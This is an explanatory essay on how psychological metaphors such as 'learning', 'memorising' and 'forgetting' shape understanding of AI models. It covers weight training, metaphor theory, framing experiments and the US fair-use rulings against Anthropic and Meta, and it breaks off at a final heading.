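# Memory and Brain-Surgery Metaphors in AI Research and Law

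## What a trained model is and how a metaphor works

People who build, use and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) describe it with words from psychology and medicine. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, "learns" from text, "memorises" some of it and sometimes "forgets". Users who dislike a company's changes to a model call them a lobotomy. Researchers describe changing a single fact in a model as surgery, and steering a model with hidden instructions as hypnosis.

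Words like "learn" and "forget" are convenient, and several now have exact technical meanings, but they also lead readers to expect models to behave like people. A person who has forgotten a phone number can't give it to anyone, and a person who has learned from a novel usually hasn't memorized the text. Whether the same is true of a model depends on what a model is and how far the comparison with people holds.

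### How training sets the weights

A language model takes in text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. Before the text reaches the model, a small program cuts it into tokens: short words, pieces of longer words, punctuation marks. "Unlearning" might become "un", "learn" and "ing". Each token has a number, and the model works only with numbers. For any stretch of text it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which usually runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. ("Predicting the next token" is the standard phrase for this, and "predict" is a borrowed word too.)

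A long chain of multiplications and additions turns the input into those probabilities. The weights are the multipliers in this chain, and a large model has billions of them. They start at random values, so the first predictions are useless. The training program takes a passage from the training data, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and computes an error, which is large if the model gave that token a low probability. For each weight, the program calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and changes the weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this process passage by passage through the training data.

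A toy model with a single weight, *w*, is enough to show the arithmetic. It chooses between only two tokens, "mat" and "moon". The passage is "The cat sat on the", and the true next token is "mat". The passage enters the model as the number *x* = 2. The model's score for "mat" is *w* × *x*, which the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*wx*)) converts into a probability between 0 and 1. "Moon" gets the remaining probability. The weight starts at −0.5.

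- The score is −1, so the probability *p* of "mat" is 0.27. The error, −ln(*p*), is 1.31.
- The slope of the error with respect to *w* is (*p* − 1) × *x* = −1.46. It is negative, so raising *w* lowers the error.
- The program moves *w* against the slope, by a tenth of its size: −0.5 + 0.146 = −0.354.
- The probability of "mat" is now 0.33 and the error 1.11.

The sentence about the cat changed one weight in the toy model from −0.5 to −0.354, but the model contains no copy of the sentence. Suppose the next passage is "The rocket landed on the", with *x* = 1 and "moon" as the true token. The same procedure moves the weight back to −0.395. Both sentences affected that value, but nobody who saw only −0.395 could tell which sentences went into it, or how many. A single weight can't hold a sentence, but people can sometimes recover text from billions of weights adjusted together, and research on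 memorisation measures how much.

After this long first round, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means using the same arithmetic to train it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as examples of good answers to questions. They then generally stop adjusting the weights and release the model. Using the model after that does not change its weights, no matter how many questions it answers.

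### Data, weights, prompt and system

In everyday talk, "the AI" can mean any of four things, and a statement that is true of one is often false of the others.

| | What it is | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text that a developer collects for training | When the developer adds or deletes files |
| Weights | The numbers that training sets | In training, fine-tuning or direct editing |
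| Prompt | The text that the model receives in use, including the conversation so far | With every message |
| System | The software around the model: search, stored chat history, filters | When the operator changes the software or its records |

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot on Monday that she is allergic to nuts, and on Friday it suggests a recipe without them. This looks like memory, but the weights haven't moved. The system saved a note on Monday and added it to Friday's prompt. If she deletes the note, and the operator keeps no other copy, the allergy is gone in the way that any deleted file is gone. Now suppose instead that her allergy stood on a web page in the training data. There is no note to delete. The developer can remove the page from the training data, but the weights stay as they were, because a finished model runs without its training data and doesn't consult it. (Her chats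 can reach the weights of a later model, if the developer trains that model on them.)

A chatbot's refusal to recite a song is just as ambiguous, because it looks the same to the user whatever the cause. It may be impossible to recover the lyrics from the model's weights. Fine-tuning may instead have made refusal the likely output, or a filter in the system may block the text before it reaches the user.

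*Metaphors we judge (AI) by* (Smit, 2026), a study of the language of copyright disputes, finds that legal writing often uses "model" and "system" as if they were the same, though the difference can decide who is liable. To separate them, Smit compares the trained model to an engine, which is useless for driving until somebody builds it into a car, and the AI system to the whole car. The US Copyright Office also separates code from weights, according to PPC Land's *US Copyright Office releases major AI training report amid intensifying copyright debate*. The Office treats code as what defines the basic structure of a neural network (the chain of arithmetic described above), and locates the copyright concern in the weights, because they reflect patterns from the training data. The distinction between data and weights also mattered when authors sued the AI company Anthropic. Smit writes that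 the 1.5 billion dollar settlement mainly concerned a library of illegally downloaded books that the company had kept, not the model.

### Source, target and carried-over inference

Smit's comparison to an engine and a car is a metaphor. The standard account of how metaphors work comes from *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), by the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson. They argue that metaphor is primarily a matter of thought and action, and only secondarily of words. Its essence is "understanding and experiencing one kind of thing in terms of another". The familiar thing is called the source, and the thing being described is called the target. In Smit's metaphor, the source is a car and the target is an AI product.

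Lakoff and Johnson's best-known examples are so ordinary that most people don't hear them as metaphors. English speakers attack a position in an argument, defend their own, and win or lose. They also spend time, invest it, budget it and run out of it. People carry over inferences along with the vocabulary. Money is a limited and therefore valuable resource, so they conclude that time is too. Lakoff and Johnson call such conclusions entailments in *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System*, an article from the same year. A plainer name is "carried-over inference", meaning a conclusion that people draw about the target because it is true of the source. People then act on these conclusions. For example, employers pay by the hour, and hotels charge by the night.

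A metaphor never fits its target completely. People talk about spending time as if it were money, but nobody can get back an hour spent on a failed repair, and there are no time banks. In a 2003 afterword, Lakoff and Johnson explain that people don't carry over an inference that would contradict what they know about the target. For example, someone who gives away a diamond no longer has it, but listeners understand that someone who gives away an idea still has it.

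That safeguard works only if the listener knows the metaphor's target. Everyone has had ideas and passed them on, but hardly anyone has comparable experience with a model's weights. A listener who hears that a model "forgot" a book may infer that the book is gone. Knowing nothing that would contradict this, the listener accepts it along with the sound inferences the word suggests. This lack of experience, more than any special falseness in the words, is why metaphors about AI need more checking than metaphors about time.

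Metaphors also hide parts of what they describe. In the heat of an argument, people lose track of the ways arguing is cooperative. The 1980 article states that "each metaphor hides more than it highlights". One of its examples is the mind as a container, as when a tune won't get out of someone's head or a brain is packed with ideas. The book has a related example from the linguist Michael Reddy, who estimated that at least 70 percent of English expressions about language treat words as containers for meaning. That metaphor hides the role of context. "Please sit in the apple juice seat" means nothing by itself, but it was clear to a guest who saw four places laid for breakfast, three with orange juice and one with apple.

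Anyone who asks what is "in" a model, or wants something taken "out", is treating the model as a container. A thing in a container has a place there and can usually be removed without disturbing the rest. The speaker assumes both are true of the model before examining its weights. The toy example casts doubt on both assumptions, because two sentences affected the same number.

Lakoff and Johnson write in the afterword that in 1980 they had two kinds of evidence for the theory, families of related words and patterns of inference, both from language. By 2003 they could list seven more, including psychological experiments and studies of gesture. The 1980 evidence supports the claim that people systematically talk about one thing in terms of another, but only experiments can settle whether a change of metaphor changes anyone's conclusions.

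Lakoff and Johnson's example of a metaphor turning into policy comes from the energy crisis of the 1970s, when President Carter declared "the moral equivalent of war". War implies an enemy and a threat to survival, so the metaphor gave Carter grounds to ask for sacrifice. The energy analyst Amory Lovins instead wrote of "hard" and "soft" paths, which drew attention to the kind of energy a country chose rather than how to get enough of it. But Carter was president, and people in power get to impose their metaphors, as the linguist Charlotte Linde remarked to Lakoff and Johnson. Judges and legislators also have this power.

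### A metaphor that runs both ways

Most of the vocabulary of AI, including "neural network", "neuron", "learning" and "intelligence", belongs to one large metaphor in which AI is a brain. Smit points out that people also use the metaphor in reverse, describing brains as computers.

*The ACE Brain* (Zanin and Papo, 2016) traces the exchange of terms between brain science and computing to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described an artificial neuron, a unit that fires when its inputs pass a threshold. They proved that networks of such units could in principle carry out very general computations, so the brain could be described as a computer with neurons as its switches. Two years later, the mathematician John von Neumann made the reverse comparison, using "organ" and "neuron" to describe the design of an electronic computer, the EDVAC. *Brains as Computers* (Brette, 2022) notes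 that the word "computer" itself meant a person who did calculations in the seventeenth century, long before it meant a machine. Brette calls the result a double metaphor. Neuroscientists explain the mind with computer terms, which seem to fit so well because engineers took them from the mind in the first place. "Memory" is one of these terms, though a computer that opens a text file does not remember its contents in the sense that people remember things.

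Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, list terms that AI took from the sciences of the brain, including "memory", "synapse" and "attention", and terms that those sciences took from computing, including "encoding", "channel" and "information processing". They argue that a borrowed term brings with it related terms and ideas from its original field. Once people speak of "machine learning", for example, it is natural to speak of "unlearning" and to ask whether machines learn as animals do. They doubt that anyone can reform the language, though they expect its technical meanings to adjust as knowledge improves.

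The memory metaphor is used in both directions. Smit notes that people commonly liken human memory to computer storage, as if a person could open a PDF in the brain, but human memory doesn't work like that. So someone who hears that a model has memorised a novel may already picture human memory as a hard disk, and may be partly comparing one machine with another without realising it.

A car metaphor helps explain AI because people understand cars. Smit's larger worry about the brain metaphor is that neither the brain nor AI is well understood, so lawyers may stop noticing the metaphor and take it literally. A legal fiction is different because everyone knows it isn't literally true, as when the law treats a company as the author of work its employee wrote.

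Researchers don't understand trained models or brains well, but the gaps in their knowledge differ. Anyone who has a model's files can read every weight exactly, and the training procedure is known arithmetic. But researchers mostly can't say which combination of weights produces a particular answer. The brain has no such file, and scientists don't agree on how to describe it. *The Brain is…*, a survey of the biomedical literature, found papers that define the brain as a computer, a prediction machine or a dynamic system. *Evolved biocultural beings (who invented computers)* quotes the philosopher John Searle on earlier comparisons, including Leibniz's mill and Freud's hydraulic systems.

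Some scientists deny that calling the brain a computer is a metaphor. Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap define a computer as any physical machinery that can in theory compute any computable function, which makes the brain literally a computer. Brette replies that a large enough pile of electronic parts would also qualify, because somebody could in theory assemble it into the right circuits. For Brette, a computer has to be something people can program, which rules out brains. Brette's argument seems stronger, but the dispute matters less here than one might expect, because two computers can store the same novel in very different ways. Even if the brain were a computer, that would not settle whether a model's weights hold a novel in anything like the way a reader's memory does.

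Chatbots may now be encouraging people to apply the metaphor in reverse. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) hypothesizes that people who talk with fluent chatbots may come to believe that human thought works like a language model, but states that no direct evidence yet shows how common this belief is.

### Three questions for each metaphor

Lakoff and Johnson thought the truth of a metaphor usually matters less than what people infer from it and do because of it. For a trained model there is a reason to keep truth in the picture: the weights exist, and researchers can test many of the inferences against them. That gives three questions to put to "learning", "forgetting", "lobotomy" and the rest:

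1. What does the metaphor lead people to infer?
2. Does the inference hold of weights?
3. Who acted on it?

Smit's engine metaphor is easy to test. It leads people to infer that a model does little without the machinery around it, that one model can go into several products, that a model wears out with use, and that a mechanic can replace a faulty part without changing the rest. The first two inferences are correct. The third is wrong, because use does not change the model's weights. The fourth is harder to judge, and researchers who edit models have spent years finding out how far it is true. Smit offers the metaphor to help lawyers decide whether a duty falls on the company that trained a model or on the one that built a product around it.

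## Whether metaphors change what people conclude

It hardly matters whether a judge reads that a model "memorised" a novel or that somebody could reconstruct the novel from its weights, unless metaphors change what people think. Lakoff and Johnson thought they do, but their original evidence was all linguistic. Most later work copies or disputes an experiment about crime in an invented city.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

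Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote down what Addison should do.

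To predict how each metaphor would affect people's answers, Thibodeau and Boroditsky first asked 28 other people how to deal with a real beast or a real virus loose in a city. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it, and everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop the spread. The researchers therefore expected the beast version to produce more calls for police and prisons, and the virus version more calls for better schools and less poverty. The results fit this prediction, with 74 percent of the beast group proposing enforcement, compared with 56 percent of the virus group.

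In a second experiment, this time online, the two texts differed by a single word ("Crime is a beast/virus ravaging the city"), and the gap was about as large, 71 percent against 54. Thinking of the word was not enough to produce the gap, since the two groups answered alike when people first gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor. The position of the metaphor may matter too. When the sentence came at the start, 40 percent of the beast group and 22 percent of the virus group chose to look further into policing and prisons, but the difference disappeared when it came at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that a metaphor works by shaping how readers take in what follows, though that conclusion rests on fewer than 200 people in each experiment.

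When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked students which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3 percent picked the metaphor. Most picked the crime figures.

### The failed replication and the reply

These experiments had no neutral version, so the beast, the virus or both could have caused the gap. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem". They also suspected that phrases that fit both metaphors, such as "defense systems have weakened", were strengthening the metaphors' effect, so they wrote a second text without such phrases. Participants ranked the same five policies as in Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), where the metaphor had again made a difference.

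Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor in any of four experiments, with or without the supporting phrases. The first three had about 250 people each and could easily have missed a small effect, so the researchers ran a fourth with 1,026. In the two experiments that measured opinion before and after, reading about crime made participants want more enforcement, whichever word the text used.

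Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, blamed one item on the list: "Develop neighborhood watch programs and do more community outreach." The average rating from 35 people in 2011 put it slightly on the enforcement side, but the average from 242 people in 2014 put it on the reform side. They reanalysed part of the fourth experiment together with their own new data, covering 876 people in all. When they counted the item as reform, 34 percent of people who read the beast metaphor and 30 percent of those who read the virus metaphor chose enforcement. When they counted it as enforcement, as in the old coding, the virus group appeared to favour enforcement more.

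A result is weak evidence if it reverses when one answer changes category, even if there is a decent reason for the change. The reply also includes a cleaner test with only two options, more street patrols or better schools. In that test, the metaphor made a difference of about eight percentage points, which narrowly met the usual threshold for statistical significance.

| Experiment | People analysed | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
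|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2011, several metaphorical phrases | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2011, one word | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| Steen and colleagues 2014, largest experiment, top-ranked policy | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2015, two options | 521 | 61% | 53% |

(In the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues, another 329 people read "Crime is a problem", and 56 percent of them chose enforcement.)

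The 2011 paper described the metaphor's effect as larger than the difference between Democrats and Republicans. But in the later two-option test, 71 percent of Republicans and 49 percent of Democrats chose patrols, a gap nearly three times as large as the one between the beast and virus metaphors. However, *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* reports that the original effect reappeared.

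### How large an effect survives

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) pooled 91 experiments with 34,783 participants, which gives broader evidence than one disputed text about crime. Each experiment compared a metaphorical message on a political topic with a non-metaphorical one, so the analysis included the four experiments by Steen and colleagues but excluded the 2011 beast and virus study. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve and half the readers of a plain text favour a policy, an effect of that size means about 54 percent of the readers of a metaphorical version would favour it.

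When Brugman and colleagues separated the studies by kind of metaphor, they found an effect of 0.04 for metaphorical words, such as a currency "under fire", and 0.22 for metaphorical concepts, where the comparison organises the whole message. For example, a news story can treat an election as a game by reporting only who is ahead, without using any sporting words. Part of the difference between the two effects may have little to do with metaphor, because a story about who is ahead also contains different facts from a story about tax policy.

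Metaphors also changed beliefs (what is happening, who is to blame) more than attitudes (which policy is better). For metaphorical words alone, the effect was 0.27 on beliefs and 0.03 on attitudes. The figure for beliefs comes from only 16 studies and could plausibly range from 0.06 to 0.48. The effect on beliefs still matters here because "the model contains the book" is a belief about a fact. In the example above, an effect of 0.27 would raise the share of readers from 50 percent to about 61 percent.

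Even these figures may be a little high. Effects were larger in journal articles (0.13) than in dissertations, conference papers and book chapters (0.05), perhaps because journals prefer positive results, though the difference could be due to chance. An earlier meta-analysis, Sopory and Dillard's *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (2002), also found a small correlation (0.07) between metaphor and attitude change.

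Studies have found that metaphors shift opinion slightly on average, and probably shift factual beliefs by more, but they have not supported the stronger claim that one well-chosen word can swing a policy debate. It is hard to say whether AI is an average case. Steen and colleagues mention the hypothesis that a metaphor matters only when readers need it to understand the subject, and suggest that their participants understood crime well enough without one. If that hypothesis is right, metaphors would probably have larger effects for AI, because few people understand model weights that well. But Brugman and colleagues found that metaphorical concepts had about half as much effect on topics in science and education as on other topics, which suggests smaller effects for AI.

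### A chatbot described as a toddler

Experiments on AI have mostly measured how people rate a product. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues had participants plan a trip from Montreal with what they believed was a chatbot. Hired customer-support workers actually typed the answers. Some participants had read that the chatbot's makers modelled it on a toddler or an inexperienced teenager, others on a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant, and a control group got no description. The workers didn't know what each participant had read. The researchers excluded 13 people who suspected a human, leaving 140.

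The descriptions did change expectations. Before the conversation, people who had read a low-competence metaphor (toddler or teenager) rated the bot's expected usability at 2.4 on a five-point scale, while those who had read a high-competence one rated it at 3.1. After the conversation the order reversed, with the low-competence group rating it 4.0 and the high-competence group 3.6. The low-competence group was also more willing to keep using the bot (4.25 against 3.42), a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations and far larger than any in the political experiments. Khadpe and colleagues' explanation is that people judge a product against their expectations, so competent help from a "toddler" is a pleasant surprise. This creates a dilemma for companies, because in a further study people were more drawn to try a bot with a competent-sounding description.

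The reversal depended on fifteen minutes of direct use. A traveller who expects the bot to perform like a toddler quickly finds out that it can book a flight. Ordinary use doesn't correct someone who hears that a model has "forgotten" a book, because a refusal looks the same whether the model has lost the text or is withholding it. For claims about weights, the more relevant result is therefore what people expected before they used the bot, and those expectations followed the metaphor.

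For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng's team collected more than 12,000 responses from Americans over a year about how they picture AI, and grouped them into 20 dominant metaphors. Those metaphors, together with how human, warm and competent people took AI to be, accounted for about a fifth of the variation in trust. This is a correlation, so it may be that people call AI a "thief" because they already distrust it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) comes closer to showing cause and effect, because the researchers chose how to present the models. People watched a few minutes of video about language models, then rated the models' mental capacities. Presenting the models as companions changed which capacities viewers attributed to them. But a video about companionship changes much more than a word, so it resembles the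 metaphorical concepts in the political studies.

### What a judgment or a statute can show

The crime experiments and the travel-planning study tested students, online workers and members of a consumer panel, not judges or legislators. Metaphors might influence a judge less, because a judge reads months of argument from two sides, each with its own preferred metaphor, while participants in the crime experiments read one paragraph. But a judge in an AI case may know less about weights than an ordinary citizen knows about crime, which could make the metaphor more influential.

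*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) provides a design for a direct test. Participants give their views on AI, read a packet about language models or recommendation systems in either human-like or plain wording, and then give their views again. A version for lawyers could hold the facts of a copyright dispute constant, write "the model memorised the novel" in one packet and "a near-exact copy of the novel can be reconstructed from the weights" in the other, and ask whether the model contains a copy. The plain wording would need to be chosen carefully. Thibodeau and Boroditsky point out that "problem" differs from "beast" in vividness as well as literalness, and any long technical phrase that replaces "memorised" would differ from it in both ways too.

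Without such tests, people who study the law's metaphors have to rely on judgments, statutes and the debates behind them. They can see which words a judge used, but not whether the judge would have ruled differently with other words. The judge may have reached the conclusion first and picked the metaphor to explain it. A judge who doesn't mention a metaphor's influence may still have been influenced by it, since the students in the Addison experiment credited the statistics and overlooked the metaphor. A metaphor's effect on a statute is even harder to determine, because legislators can vote for the same sentence for different reasons.

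A reader can check whether an argument depends on its metaphor by restating the metaphor literally. For example, a court might reason that a model learns from books as a student does, and therefore keeps no copy of them. Literally, the premise is that training adjusted the model's weights to reduce prediction errors on the books. That doesn't establish whether a copy can be recovered, so the conclusion depends on the comparison to a student. If the court had also cited a failed attempt to extract the text, the conclusion would have some support without the comparison. This check can find gaps in the written reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the metaphor influenced the judge.

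### How researchers write

Courts and newspapers get much of their vocabulary from researchers, and researchers use more human-like wording than they did. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured it in 158,847 computer science abstracts from January 2023 to December 2024. (LLM stands for large language model.) Their program takes a sentence such as "The model understands the question", blanks out "the model", and has a small language model estimate which pronoun fits the gap. The score is

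log [ P(he or she) / P(it) ].

If "he" and "she" together get a probability of 0.3 and "it" gets 0.2, the ratio is 1.5, its logarithm is positive, and the sentence counts as human-like. An abstract counts as human-like if it has at least one such sentence.

By this measure, the share of human-like abstracts rose from 34 to 40 percent in two years. Among papers that mention language models, it rose from just over 40 percent to 48. In an older collection of papers on language processing, the share rose from 5 percent in 2007 to 11 percent in 2022. The method is crude. It picks up sentences in which a model takes the place of a person, and doesn't count words like "memory" or "learning" as such. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, suggest that grammar itself contributes, because the subject of an active verb such as "says" seems to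 be someone who intends to say something. They add that experts slip into this kind of language too.

Ibrahim and Cheng are more interested in the assumptions behind the words, such as the idea that a model should work through a problem in sentences, as a person might when thinking aloud. That assumption led researchers to chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The technique improved results on hard problems, but the assumption may also have slowed the search for alternatives, such as feeding a model's internal numbers back in without turning them into words. They want researchers to stop relying on human comparisons by default, but not to give them up.

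### Should science drop the words?

In the 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked programmers who fool themselves with what he called wishful mnemonics. A programmer names a procedure UNDERSTAND, then treats the name as evidence that the program understands. McDermott's remedy was to call it something like G0034 and see whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood anything. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (So, Cheng and Murthy, 2026) quotes a similar warning from 1986 by Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the early chatbot ELIZA. Weizenbaum thought that easy talk of computers that see, decide and understand dulls people's ability to judge their own work.

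LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, are more worried about the effect on everyone else. Polysemy means that one word has several related senses, which is normal and usually harmless. They call it strategic when speakers benefit from keeping two senses available. In the characteristic AI version, which they call "glosslighting," a researcher or company uses a familiar word that has a narrow technical definition, lets the audience take it in the familiar sense, and falls back on the definition when someone objects. Even if nobody intends this, they count a use as strategic if its effects are foreseeable and institutions reward it.

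Their example of "reasoning" is a good one. The paper that popularised chain-of-thought prompting leaves open whether the network is actually reasoning, but its title says the method "elicits reasoning". Readers who see only the title miss the caveat, which is still available as an answer to critics. The example shows that the claim can be read two ways, but experiments would have to show how many readers take the wrong reading. We shouldn't assume that many do, since single words have only a small effect on attitudes, but the larger effect on beliefs is a reason not to dismiss the worry.

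The best-known defence of metaphor in science is the philosopher Richard Boyd's 1979 essay *Metaphor and Theory Change*. Boyd accepted that some scientific metaphors are only teaching aids. Physicists who compare an atom to a tiny solar system, for example, can also describe it literally. Other metaphors, he argued, are part of the theory itself, because scientists do not yet have a literal way to say the same thing. Boyd's main examples came from psychologists who described thought as information processing and memory as a store from which people retrieve things. They did not know exactly how far the comparison held, and Boyd thought this made it useful. It let them refer to something they only partly understood, and testing the comparison gave them a programme of research.

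Boyd defends such metaphors on the condition that scientists keep investigating the comparison, which McDermott could have accepted. A programmer who names part of a program UNDERSTAND and investigates no further doesn't meet that condition. "Memorise" comes closer to meeting it because researchers test whether a near-exact copy of a training item can be reconstructed, and a model can fail that test. They would gain little by replacing the word with a code like G0034. The problem LaCroix and colleagues describe arises when readers see the word without the test, which is a stronger reason to give readers the definition than to stop researchers from using the word.

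## Learning: is training a model like a person reading?

In computing, a program "learns" if it gets better at a task by processing examples. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, a US appeals court opinion, defines machine learning roughly as software analysing inputs paired with outputs until it improves at recognising which output suits which input. The toy model that raised its probability for "mat" after a single adjustment learned in this sense. When people say that a person has learned something, they mean that experience has lastingly changed what the person knows or can do, and they usually assume some understanding.

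Model training and human reading both leave a lasting change, and both help with cases that weren't among the examples. Someone who has read two hundred sonnets can write a new one, and so can a model. Neither needs to keep the originals, though either may be able to recite some of them.

They also differ in ways that matter in court. The facts about models in this table come mainly from two June 2025 rulings by the US District Court for the Northern District of California: the *Order on Fair Use* (2025), in a case against Anthropic, and the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), in a case against Meta.

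| | A person reading | A model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | None, if the reader has a bought or borrowed book | A working copy, a cleaned copy and a copy in tokens, which the developer's software copies repeatedly. Anthropic said it could not practically estimate the total. |
| Scale | About 3,100 books in sixty years, at one a week | Hundreds of thousands of books, or millions if the developer uses only books |
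| Speed of writing afterwards | Months or years for a book | A tiny fraction of that time |
| After the learning | The person goes on learning from every book and conversation | The weights stay fixed until the developer trains the model again |
| Sale | Nobody can own or duplicate the reader | The developer can duplicate the model and sell access. Claude earned Anthropic over a billion dollars a year by 2025. |

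### The argument in Bartz v. Anthropic

US copyright law lets authors stop others from copying their work, subject to a defence called fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Under the first factor, they mainly ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning it adds something new with a different purpose and doesn't simply replace the original.

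The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic for copying their books to build a library and to train the models behind Claude. It was their own side that brought up human learning. They argued that training a model on books was like using books to teach a person to read and write, and that authors should therefore be able to forbid it. Judge William Alsup accepted the comparison and drew the opposite conclusion. Smit lays out the reasoning in steps, which come to this:

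1. People may learn freely from books. They may have to pay for a copy, but nobody can charge them each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing.
2. Training a model is learning.
3. So authors cannot forbid training as such.

Alsup kept returning to the comparison. The authors complained that Anthropic wanted its models to memorise their creative expression, and he answered that a person could memorise all the modern classics and write in a blend of their styles without breaking copyright law. They also complained that models would cause an explosion of competing works. Alsup assumed this was true, but thought it no different from complaining about "training schoolchildren to write well".

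Smit objects to the claim that training is learning, arguing that Alsup took a metaphor literally, so his conclusion doesn't follow. But the claim that people may learn freely has a problem too, probably a worse one. People may read freely because reading a book doesn't copy it. A student who photocopies a whole novel to study its style has made a copy, and needs permission or a defence such as fair use. Anthropic copied each book several times before the training computations began. Even if a model learned exactly as a student does, authors who couldn't object to the learning could still object to the copying.

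Alsup also gave reasons for finding training transformative that don't depend on comparing the model to a reader. Anthropic filtered the models' output before it reached the public, and the authors didn't claim that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy. A program that writes new text in response to prompts also has a different purpose from a novel. His ruling on market harm has less support without the comparison to schoolchildren. It would rest mostly on the general principle that the Copyright Act exists to promote original works, not to protect authors from competition.

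The comparison also did not excuse everything Anthropic had done. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and Alsup refused to treat keeping them in a permanent library as fair use.

### The same comparison, used against Meta

Two days later, Judge Vincent Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors had sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. Chhabria called Alsup's comparison to schoolchildren an "inapt analogy". In his view, teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with very little time or creativity.

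The judges agreed, however, that training is transformative. Chhabria had to defend this against law professors who supported the authors and who also compared models with human readers. Their *Amicus Brief of Copyright Law Professors* (2025), a submission from outsiders to the case, contends that training a model is not relevantly different from educating a human author. It argues that Meta's use was not transformative because education is already one of the purposes of a book.

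The professors add that gaining knowledge or skill has never been enough to make copying fair. If it were, almost all unauthorised copying would be fair, since people learn from nearly everything they read, watch or hear. Human authors have paid, directly or indirectly, for most of the works they learned from, but Meta wanted its model to compete with those authors without paying.

Comparing a model to a reader can therefore support opposite conclusions. The comparison helps the AI company if a judge asks whether authors may control what others learn from their books, but hurts it if the judge asks whether the company has put the books to a new use. The professors' point about copying is strong and shows the gap in Alsup's first step. Their claim about purpose is weaker because it works only at a very general level, where "imparting knowledge and skill" describes a novel, a cookery course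 and a flight simulator alike.

Chhabria's order gives two differences between training and reading. The first is that a model learns by predicting words billions or trillions of times, which isn't how people read. This is true but not decisive, since two very different processes can serve the same purpose. The second, more relevant difference is how many people benefit. A professor who copies a book for a student helps one person, whereas Meta was building a tool that anyone could use to write, translate or program. Chhabria thought this could multiply creative expression in a way that teaching individuals does not. One model's ability to serve any number of people counts in Meta's favor here, but it also makes the flood of competing books possible.

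Chhabria rejected the comparison in an order that also describes models that "learn to understand language" and have a "memory". A judge can evidently use human vocabulary for models and still reject an inference that usually comes with it.

### Where the judges parted

Chhabria considered three ways in which training might harm the market for a book:

- **Reproducing the text.** Neither side's expert could get Llama to output more than 50 words of any of the authors' books, even with prompts designed for the purpose.
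- **Lost licence fees.** Chhabria rejected this as circular. Anyone who copies without permission could have paid for permission, so if the unpaid fee counted as harm, authors would win this factor every time. Alsup had also refused to count these fees.
- **Dilution.** Readers might buy machine-written books instead of human ones, even if the machine-written books copy nobody's text.

Chhabria took dilution very seriously. He thought machine-written books probably wouldn't hurt sales of Agatha Christie's books, but might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. Lesser-known biographies and typical romance or spy novels seemed to him especially vulnerable. He added that the harm should be measured against a world in which companies train models without copyrighted books. Those models might also write competing books, but presumably worse ones.

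Meta won because the authors had barely mentioned dilution and offered no real evidence of it. Chhabria stressed that the ruling did not make Meta's training lawful in general, and he expected authors with better evidence to win many later cases. Smit reads the decision as treating unauthorised training as unfair in principle, which fits what Chhabria expected in later cases but not the result in this one.

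Smit also thinks the two judges' attitudes to the metaphor affected their rulings. That may be right, but two rulings are too few to show it. The judges disagreed about whether competition from non-infringing books is a harm that copyright law should prevent, a question that research on how models learn can't answer. Their disagreement didn't come from the facts, since Alsup had assumed that the flood of books would come.

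Campaigners still disagree on this point. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, argues in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed in a case against Anthropic, that the law does not recognise dilution as a harm. EFF and Chamber of Progress made a similar argument in another case that August, in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026). On the other side, the Copyright Alliance, which represents creators, calls the schoolchildren comparison absurd in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, citing the speed and scale at which models work and how much they can memorise.

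### The reverse reductio

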